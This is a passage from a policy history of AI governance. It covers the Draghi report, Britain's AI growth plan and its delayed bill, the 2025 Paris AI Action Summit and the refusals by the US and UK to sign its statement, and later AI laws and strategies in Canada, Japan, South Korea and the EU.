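In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and Italian prime minister, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* at the request of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The report gave the EU an authoritative version of the competitiveness argument. Draghi estimated that the EU needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4% to 4.7% of its GDP. For AI alone, the EU had previously set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment, according to the European Court of Auditors (2024).

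Draghi thought Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and that AI offered it another chance. About 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market. He blamed this partly on regulation. The EU had around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Between 2008 and 2021, nearly 30% of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

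He complained that the AI Act reflected European lawmakers' tendency to dictate business practices in advance to prevent harm that may never happen. His example was the Act's computing threshold for foundation models, which he noted that some of the best models already exceeded. This objection is slightly odd, because the threshold exists to catch the best models. His stronger point was that the Act overlaps with the EU's data protection law and that national authorities apply the two laws differently. He recommended simplifying the rules, testing products under regulators' supervision and giving European companies more computing power, but he did not propose repealing the Act.

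Defenders of the AI Act replied that it could hardly have caused a gap that had opened years earlier. It had entered into force only in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models would not apply for another year. The Act could still discourage future investment, however, and companies may respond to a law before it takes effect.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, had answered the wider claim in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributed Europe's weakness in technology to its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent. Draghi agreed with much of this, and most of his proposals concerned investment and the single market rather than regulation. They differed mainly on how much regulation contributed to the weakness. His count of laws and regulators does not settle that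 question, because it does not measure what each one costs.

Other defenders accepted the goal of competitiveness and claimed that the Act served it. When negotiators reached their deal in 2023, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, called it a "launchpad" for European start-ups in the global AI race. He argued that clear rules in one large market would help companies grow. By late 2024, both sides in Brussels were judging a safety law partly by its effect on growth, which made it harder to defend any rule that prevented harm but cost money and did nothing for growth.

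Draghi's report came too late to influence the name of the Paris summit. It probably mattered more for what the EU did afterwards, including its moves to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act.

### Britain's plan and the missing bill

Britain's Labour Party came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules, which Sunak had avoided, for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's legislative programme, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The wording was cautious, and no bill followed.

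Within days of the election, the government also commissioned a growth strategy from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative in preparing the Bletchley summit. His plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. In the foreword, technology secretary Peter Kyle warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China.

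Clifford mainly argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He reasoned that frontier models in 2024 took 10,000 times more computing power to train than those of 2019, and that similar growth would make AI a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. The countries that built the leading systems would then decide how they worked, including how safe they were, and other countries would have to accept their decisions. Since the existing companies were too far ahead for private investors to fund a challenger alone, the state would have to help create one. He cited Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's development board in the 1960s as examples to follow.

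He accepted that AI progress might slow, but thought Britain would lose more by investing too little than too much. His 50 recommendations included:

- expanding the government's computing capacity for AI research at least 20-fold by 2030
- "AI Growth Zones", with faster planning approval and better access to power for data centres
- a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in companies and form partnerships with them
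- requiring regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI growth

More radically, he suggested that if regulators proved too cautious, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could override a sector's rules by issuing trial licences for AI products.

Clifford did not regard safety as an obstacle, however. He wanted the government to keep expanding the AI Safety Institute, which he called a growing source of international influence, and to "act quickly" to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. He asked ministers to ensure that any such rules preserved the trust the institute had built with companies. The institute's record weakens his argument about makers and takers a little, because it had given Britain influence over American models without Britain building any of its own.

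His plan also shows how these arguments spread between countries. He cited the French Commission's estimate that France would need three times as many AI graduates within a decade. He also urged Britain to make its copyright rules for AI training at least as competitive as the EU's, the one area where European regulation was the more attractive model for a British growth strategy.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed the plan in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). He said some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them while others would have to buy them, and promised to make Britain "an AI superpower". Ministers agreed to the 20-fold expansion and pointed to more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres announced since July. On regulation, they said only that they would set out their approach.

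The bill was then repeatedly delayed. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay aligned with the Trump administration. A few months later, the paper reported that ministers now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. The speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI and other products in controlled conditions, according to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026).

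Pressure for legislation grew again in autumn 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. His argument was also a strange one for the government to make, since its strategy was to have national champions at the frontier.

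On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider using the bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers also tabled a clause that would give them broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

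In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to access models or halt their deployment. The committee supported its case with the economic argument that people will not adopt AI they don't trust and that Britain could export its expertise in testing. Sunak had argued much the same in 2023, but the committee wanted the safeguards in law.

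On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated British law. He hopes to reach that agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. As of early December, the government had set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

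## February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, four weeks after the British growth plan came out and three weeks after Donald Trump took office. By then officials had nearly finished the joint statement. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, discussed drafts with member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent them a final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The statement therefore reflects what governments could agree on in January. The speeches and investment announcements are better evidence of what leaders wanted people to remember.

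### The Paris Statement

The signatories set six priorities: making AI more accessible; ensuring that it is safe, ethical and trustworthy; helping innovation while avoiding market concentration; deploying AI in ways that benefit workers; making it environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance. The actions that followed were modest. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories also welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use, and said they needed a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

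The summit statement contains little competitiveness rhetoric. The signatories hoped that innovation would drive "industrial recovery and development" and that AI would bring sustainable growth, but they never mentioned competitiveness or a race. They gave more space to digital divides, developing countries and the environment.

The signatories of the summit statement gave safety one short paragraph. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments "launched there", and promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological or cyber attacks, loss of human control, model testing, the safety institutes or the *International AI Safety Report*, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. They also did not mention the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had agreed to propose before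 Paris, or say that this work was late.

The speeches had no effect on this paragraph of the AI Action Summit statement. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, includes a draft dated 30 January with identical wording. The version that EU delegations received on 7 February also has the same wording.

It is less clear who wanted the paragraph so thin. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the text leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. If so, the United States got its way only on existential risk, because the final text names the UN General Assembly and makes sustainability a priority. The French organisers probably needed little persuading on that point. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit,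 had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Member states discussed the first draft six days before Trump's inauguration, so a stronger paragraph could in principle have been removed in late January, but the final one is about what one would expect from the themes France had already chosen.

Fifty-eight countries signed the declaration, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, though reported counts range from 57 to 61 countries. The same list of signatories appears in the English text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada and in the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). It adds Cambodia to the 57 countries that the presidency first published. The Press Association's "57 countries", in the Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's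 best'*, is consistent with this list because the agency counted the Vatican separately. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports 60 countries, probably because it counted the two regional bodies. A report by Climate Action gives 61 countries, which matches neither list.

China signed the Paris statement, having signed neither of the Seoul texts. Besides the United States and Britain, four countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The RUSI analysis counts such absences as refusals, but a country may be missing for more mundane reasons, and none of the four drew public attention to its absence.

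### Macron's €109 billion

Competitiveness was much more prominent on stage. Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors and executives at the Grand Palais (transcript in Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He said that France and Europe wanted to accelerate and "reduce the gap", that France was "back in the race", and that the summit was about why investors should choose France and Europe for AI. He offered them 35 sites for data centres and plenty of low-carbon electricity, more than three quarters of it nuclear, and contrasted Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug" in France. He also promised to raise the number of AI specialists France trains each year from 40,000 to 100,000.

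He then said that Europe was "most of the time too slow" and that France and the EU would simplify their rules to keep pace with the rest of the world. His model was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral after the 2019 fire, which had a fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge. Most of his examples were permits for data centres or clinical trials, which have little to do with frontier risk. He also mentioned authorisation to bring AI products to market, which could cover the AI Act.

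Macron still supported some regulation. The next day he told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", the BBC reported. But on the first evening the protections he named were for copyright, human creativity and children. CSIS noted that he had left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the basis of the EU's approach since 2020. He also said nothing about severe harm from advanced models.

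The main announcement was €109 billion of private investment. That is more than four times the €25 billion of public money that the French AI Commission had requested over five years. The largest pledges came from abroad:

| Investor | Pledge | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates, through the MGX fund | Up to €50 billion | A one-gigawatt AI campus |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion by 2030 | Mostly data centres (€15 billion) |
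| Digital Realty (US) | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo (US) | $5 billion at first | Energy for AI |
| Amazon (US) | More than €1.2 billion, within a €6 billion plan to 2031 | Cloud infrastructure |
| Equinix (US) | €630 million | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |

The figures come from Reuters, Verdict and Managers, a Tunisian business magazine. The Emirati and Canadian pledges make up almost two thirds of the total if the Emirati money reaches its upper limit.

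Some of the money had already been pledged. Amazon had made its €1.2 billion pledge in May 2024 at Choose France, Macron's yearly meeting for foreign investors, and Macron himself said that the investments would be "confirmed" at the summit. The earlier pledges that can be identified make up only about 1% of the total, however, and the bigger doubt is how firm the rest was. Reuters reported only that the Emirati financing "could hit" €50 billion in the years ahead, and the cloud company Fluidstack had signed only a memorandum of understanding.

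Macron claimed that the total he announced matched recent American announcements after adjusting for the size of the two markets. But the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) proposed a plan for AI computing and energy that would need €250 billion to €300 billion in France alone, more than twice that total.

The pledges served growth better than sovereignty, because foreign investors would own most of the new capacity. Macron argued for sovereignty separately, urging European companies to "buy European" and praising a new agreement between Mistral and the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën.

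### Von der Leyen's €200 billion

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke the next day. She described Paris as the third summit on AI safety and said the earlier ones had laid the groundwork for it, "But this Summit is focused on action" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She treated safety as a stage that governments had largely completed. This overstated their progress, because the thresholds due before Paris did not exist. She also said, according to CSIS, that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

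Von der Leyen's plan, InvestAI, aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion. The EU would contribute €50 billion. The other €150 billion, three quarters of the total, was a pledge that more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, had announced the day before. She said the EU would "top up" their money, Fortune (2025) reported. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites for developing the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

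This was close to what Draghi had asked for five months earlier, though far smaller than the investment gap he had estimated. It was a serious step in industrial policy. It did not require the EU to weaken any safety rule, and an EU that trained its own frontier models would have had more reason to test them. It hurt safety diplomacy mainly by drawing attention away from it. Heads of government had only one day together, and the hosts mostly wanted the coverage to be about investment.

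### Vance's speech and the American refusal

US Vice President JD Vance, giving his first speech abroad in office, spoke just before von der Leyen and left without hearing her. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he began, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He also said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

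US Vice President JD Vance argued that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He suggested that large companies often ask for safety rules because the rules keep smaller competitors out. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for pushing American companies towards censorship, and its data protection law for burdening small firms. He wanted AI to raise wages rather than replace workers, and enough energy to run it. He also warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments, which most listeners took to mean China.

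Vance and his hosts agreed on more than the headlines implied. In CSIS's view, Macron had already shifted the emphasis from rights and risks to opportunity and investment, a change Vance clearly approved of. They disagreed about whether Europe could regulate American companies and who should lead in AI. Vance offered partnership on the understanding that the United States would stay ahead, while European leaders had come to Paris to say that the race was still open.

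The United States did not sign the summit statement and gave no official reason. Officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral institutions, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This is plausible, since the administration was ending diversity programmes at home. A week earlier, Transformer had predicted the refusal on the same grounds, based on the draft.

France had cut the safety content of the summits to a paragraph, and the statement contained almost nothing on severe harm. The United States still refused to sign, over language that had been added for the benefit of developing countries and campaigners. Talking less about danger did not keep the United States on board, if anyone in Paris had hoped it would.

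### Why Britain refused

The British refusal was more surprising, because Britain had founded the summit series. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, attended in place of Keir Starmer. The government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or address "harder questions around national security". A spokesman for Starmer added that the statement did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security". When reporters asked about Washington, he replied, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

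The text gives this account some support. The paragraph on governance mostly repeats existing promises to set up a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, and the signatories did not discuss how AI could help someone attack a country. Britain had spent more than any other government on studying that risk. Britain also signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it was not avoiding French initiatives in general. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a second RUSI article, suggests that Britain may have refused in order to defend the Bletchley legacy, because it saw its safety expertise as a competitive advantage. Sunak had used the same reasoning in 2023.

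British ministers never said what changes they had wanted to the declaration. On the day, the minister responsible for AI said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). Two weeks later Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team, then repeated the official reasons (Vallance (2025), *Artificial Intelligence*). In April a Liberal Democrat peer, Baroness Kramer, asked him which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament (2025), *AI*). In July the minister for gambling and heritage wrote to another peer after taking his question in the chamber. The letter (Twycross (2025)) repeats the same two objections in almost the same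 words and does not identify the passages the government objected to.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the UK government disagreed with. It was also odd for the government to refuse a weak, non-binding text because of what it left out, especially when refusing risked offending France, a close ally.

A fair amount of evidence supports the other reading, that Britain was following the United States. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British safety institute, told Transformer that if the Americans declined, Britain "should strongly consider" declining too. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain was trying not to provoke him. The delay to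 the AI bill, reported that same month, also fits this reading. Later that week the government renamed its safety institute and announced an agreement with the American company Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that this all looked like a strategy of moving in lockstep with Trump.

None of this proves that the stated reasons were false. Law Gazette observed that the two governments had apparently refused for opposite reasons, since the British thought the text too vague and the Americans feared too much regulation. But a government can follow an ally's decision and still prefer its own explanation. The British objections were probably sincere but probably not enough on their own to make Britain refuse. If Vance had signed, it is hard to believe that Britain would have opposed France alone over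 what the text left out.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attribute Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration to its alignment with the United States and an older preference for lighter rules than the EU's. Competitiveness was probably also a factor, but it is difficult to separate from the alliance because Britain's growth plan depended on attracting data centres and AI companies, and most of the companies worth attracting were American.

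### Safety work outside the main hall

Most discussion of safety at the Paris summit took place away from the main events. Around 100 side events were held over about ten days, and several dealt with frontier risks, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, who had led the work on the *International AI Safety Report*, spoke at many of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes for RUSI that participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the official programme's discussion of the report took place in a back room.

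Many of the firms that had promised a safety framework in Seoul had published one by the time of the summit. CSIS found that none of them presented it there, and that they instead talked about innovation and showed new products. Companies had little reason to discuss their risk thresholds on stage when the host was asking for investment.

France also launched its own safety institute on 31 January. INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and studying its security, linked existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. It was a small step compared with the €109 billion of investment announced for AI in France, but it shows that the French state was still interested in testing models. Around the time of the summit, China also presented a new body as its counterpart to the Western institutes, though it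 works differently from them.

The official working group on governance spent seven months trying to map the fields that AI governance covers, including safety frameworks. Its members came from 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups. The co-chairs published the outcome under their own names (Singh and Verdier, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The version of the summit statement sent to EU delegations on 7 February had a sentence about this mapping. The final version instead returned to the wording of the January draft, in which the signatories "take notes of" discussions elsewhere. This small change is the only clear difference in substance between the three versions, and it left governments slightly less committed to the only piece of official work that covered safety.

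### Critics and defenders

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In his statement for Anthropic, he argued that AI systems could amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and that governments were not moving fast enough to keep up. He said democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly by controlling the supply of chips. He also said governments needed to deal with misuse and with systems that act against their developers' intentions, for instance by enforcing transparency about company safety plans, and to prepare for large changes in the labour market. Since he called for both safety measures and competition with authoritarian states, his statement does not support the view that caring about safety means ignoring competition. As the head of a leading developer, he also had an interest in how governments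 handled that competition.

According to Deccan Herald, Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought that leaders should at least have responded to the security concerns in the *International AI Safety Report*, and should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. His organisation urged countries not to sign the summit statement. He also said that countries had refused to sign it because it was weak (Davies (2025), *'Devoid of any meaning'*), which matches Britain's official reason but not what is known of the American one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, also in Paris, said that the only plan for achieving safety was an "open and inclusive process", which he called "completely meaningless" (Carroll (2025), *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*).

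People who cared more about present harms were not much happier. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not adequately address real-world risks, and that the summit should have said more about poorer countries' access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique complained that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Campaigners had raised roughly the same concerns about Bletchley in 2023. The Paris summit had a broader agenda, but it produced few firm commitments.

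The broader agenda had defenders. Tasioulas and colleagues, at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They think treating safety as the main purpose of regulation crowds out policies that protect workers, such as competition law and stronger unions. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a governance non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward". The organisers could also point to their consultation of 800 companies and civil society organisations. According to the summit's press kit, the respondents did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI.

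This is a reasonable defence of adding subjects to the agenda, but it does not explain why the risk thresholds were dropped, since a statement with six priorities had room for a sentence about them. The Oxford group was also disappointed in the end, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on any common approach to regulation.

A third group liked the Paris summit because of Vance's speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting precautionary regulation, and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Both were defending the speech rather than the summit statement, which the US had refused to sign.

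Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because safety, inclusion and growth would interfere with each other. He wanted a separate process for severe risks, with a narrower focus that the United States might accept. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and using the UN and other existing bodies instead.

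## 2025 and 2026: national AI policies in Canada, Asia and the European Union

Between December 2024 and June 2026, South Korea, Japan, Canada and the EU each adopted a major AI law or strategy. Their leaders gave similar speeches, justifying these policies mostly by growth. The policies themselves differed much more, and they are better evidence of what each government was willing to give up to compete.

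### Canada: from "over-indexing on warnings" to "AI for All"

In his first speech as Canada's first minister for AI, on 10 June 2025, Evan Solomon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy would benefit from AI, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). He said he would regulate mainly to protect privacy and personal data. He also said that international constraints had not worked, because the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation", and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone.

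Solomon made two arguments, the first about competitiveness. He warned of a "terrible productivity loss" if laws held back innovation, and said at a Paris trade fair that week that he feared other states would "leapfrog ahead of us", as BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports. He also argued that international rules were futile while the two leading powers refused them. The second argument is probably worse for safety diplomacy, because a minister who believes it has little reason to negotiate even rules that would cost his own companies nothing.

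The speech broke with Justin Trudeau's government more in tone than in spending. His government had already launched a C$2 billion computing strategy, including up to C$240 million for a data centre for the Toronto AI company Cohere. Business had plenty of influence on his government's bill to regulate high-impact AI systems, which never became law. Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto counted 216 businesses and industry groups and nine civil society groups among those consulted. But Trudeau had also signed the first legally binding international treaty on AI and the Paris statement.

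A week after Solomon's speech, Canada chaired the G7 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta. Every G7 member except the United States is a secondary AI power. In their statement on AI for prosperity, the leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in public services, help small firms adopt it, meet its demand for energy and widen access in developing countries. In the published text (G7, 2025), "competitiveness" appears five times and "safety" not at all. The leaders wrote of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" but promised nothing on frontier models, testing or the safety institutes, although all seven countries had endorsed work on these in Seoul a year earlier. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticised the leaders' emphasis on growth.

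The omissions are poor evidence of what Canada itself wanted, because Canadian officials needed a text that Donald Trump would accept. The commitments are easier to attribute to Canada, which launched the main public-sector project, the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge. The emphasis on adoption also matched the priorities Solomon had just announced. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto later found that members had complied with the summit's AI, quantum and digital commitments at an average rate of 91%, but many of the commitments were to do things that governments already wanted to do. Canada's contribution to the adoption roadmap included C$174 million over three years for domestic programmes, according to the Government of Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*.

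By June 2026 Canadian ministers were describing safety quite differently. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All* (Government of Canada, 2026), they called trust "the north star of this strategy" and said it was "not a brake on innovation". Their reasoning was still economic. They wanted 60% of businesses to adopt AI by 2034 and concluded that low trust and low AI literacy were holding adoption back. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity.

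The strategy emphasises sovereignty as much as trust. The government will build a public supercomputer and is finalising partnerships that could provide 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. It has also promised C$700 million of affordable computing for small firms and a C$500 million fund that can take stakes in Canadian AI companies. Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if the country kept depending on technology it did not own, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

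The strategy allocates C$50 million to safety, to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research and model evaluations. That matches the institute's original five-year budget, although the strategy mixes new money with earlier announcements. Ministers also plan a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and support for models "built with safety at their core". They cite LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, as an example of Canadian strength.

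The clearest change is in how ministers related safety to growth. In 2025 Solomon presented warnings as a distraction from the economic benefits. A year later he endorsed a strategy based on the view that people must feel protected before they will use AI. He credited a public consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions, some of them about AI safety and the welfare of children. Rishi Sunak made a similar argument in 2023, but he hoped safety would attract investors, whereas Solomon hopes it will reassure customers.

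Canadian policy changed less in substance. Trust and sovereignty were already among the four priorities Solomon named in his first speech. The laws promised in 2026 cover privacy, online safety and deepfakes, and he did not propose binding duties for developers of frontier models in either year.

Canada's position in safety talks weakened in 2025 and partly recovered in 2026, mostly through smaller groups of countries. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, partly to agree on standards for evaluating AI. Canada is also working with Britain on safety and with Australia's AI safety institute on testing. These partnerships suit a government that doubts the United States and China will accept limits on AI, but they don't address the hardest diplomatic problem, which is getting those two countries to accept them.

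### Japan: promotion without penalties

Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party adopted the aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country in a policy paper of April 2024. The paper came out a month before the Seoul summit and well before the change of government in Washington, so Japanese politicians did not get the idea from Trump. They worried that Japanese companies and workers were slow to use AI and that private investment in it was small, which it was by international standards.

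Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an act on 28 May 2025 to promote AI research, development and use. The act created a strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet, and required it to write a national plan. The act's basic principles include maintaining Japan's research capacity and strengthening its international competitiveness.

The law's provisions on risk are brief. The government can investigate cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance or advice, and companies have a duty to cooperate. The law includes no fines and bans no kind of AI. Officials defended this partly by arguing that existing laws on crime, copyright and personal data still applied. Those laws cover a deepfake used for fraud reasonably well, but they do much less about a model that could help someone build a weapon, since the harm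 would come before any prosecution.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet approved Japan's first national AI plan in December 2025. The plan kept the goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and called for a stronger national safety institute.

Japan had no stricter AI rules before its 2025 law, so the law was not a retreat from safety. During its G7 presidency in 2023, Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code recommends testing models, reducing risks before release and reporting what systems can and cannot do. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a common questionnaire that the OECD runs. The 2025 law takes the same voluntary approach at home and commits Japan to a leading role in international cooperation.

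Japan's position in safety talks did not change, but other governments' use of its work shifted slightly away from safety. At Kananaskis, the G7 leaders planned, in an annex about adoption, to draw on the Hiroshima process to "foster trust" among small firms and their customers. In that text at least, a code written to manage the risks of advanced models was being used to promote AI.

### South Korea: third place and a binding law

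In September 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea should be one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. His successor and political opponent, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025 and kept the goal of reaching the top three, promising 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of public and private investment. The government chose five teams to compete to build a national foundation model and supported them with chips and data. By Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, South Korea was already third, though far behind China.

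South Korea now has one of the few laws with safety duties for powerful models. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with support from both main parties on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching Yoon over his declaration of martial law. The act came into force on 22 January 2026.

Much of the act is industrial policy. It authorises support for data centres, start-ups, training data and exports. But legislators also placed duties on developers whose models use more than a set amount of computing power in training. These developers must:

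- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the model
- set up a system to monitor safety incidents and respond to them
- report the results to the science ministry

The government set the threshold by decree at 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and added further conditions. Separate rules cover "high-impact" uses of AI in areas such as health care, energy and hiring, and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

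The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a large AI company. A developer that neglects its risk assessment can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct this. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, to give firms time to prepare. Start-ups had complained that they were not ready, and in a survey by Startup Alliance, a support organisation, about 98% of AI start-ups had no proper compliance plan.

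The competitiveness argument affected the Korean law, though mostly in its enforcement. The high threshold had a similar effect, since it probably covers the largest American models before any Korean one. A Korean company could therefore support the safety duties without expecting to have to meet them soon. The duties still matter, because governments at Bletchley and Seoul were worried about the largest models.

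South Korea's formal position grew stronger. It hosted the 2024 summit, which produced voluntary promises, and less than two years later it put related duties into law. Whether this gives its diplomats more influence depends on what the ministry does after the grace period, which had not ended as of December 2026.

### The European Union: a delay for some rules and not for others

The Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025, two months after Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris. The plan included at least 13 AI factories built around public supercomputers, up to five much larger gigafactories, and a goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission was still cautious on regulation, offering companies a service desk to help them comply with the AI Act and asking them where the rules were causing trouble.

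In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

In November the Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The delay applied mainly to high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit assessment and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under the original proposal, the length of the high-risk delay depended on when technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Council and the European Parliament preferred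 fixed dates. They also shortened a separate grace period for marking AI-generated content.

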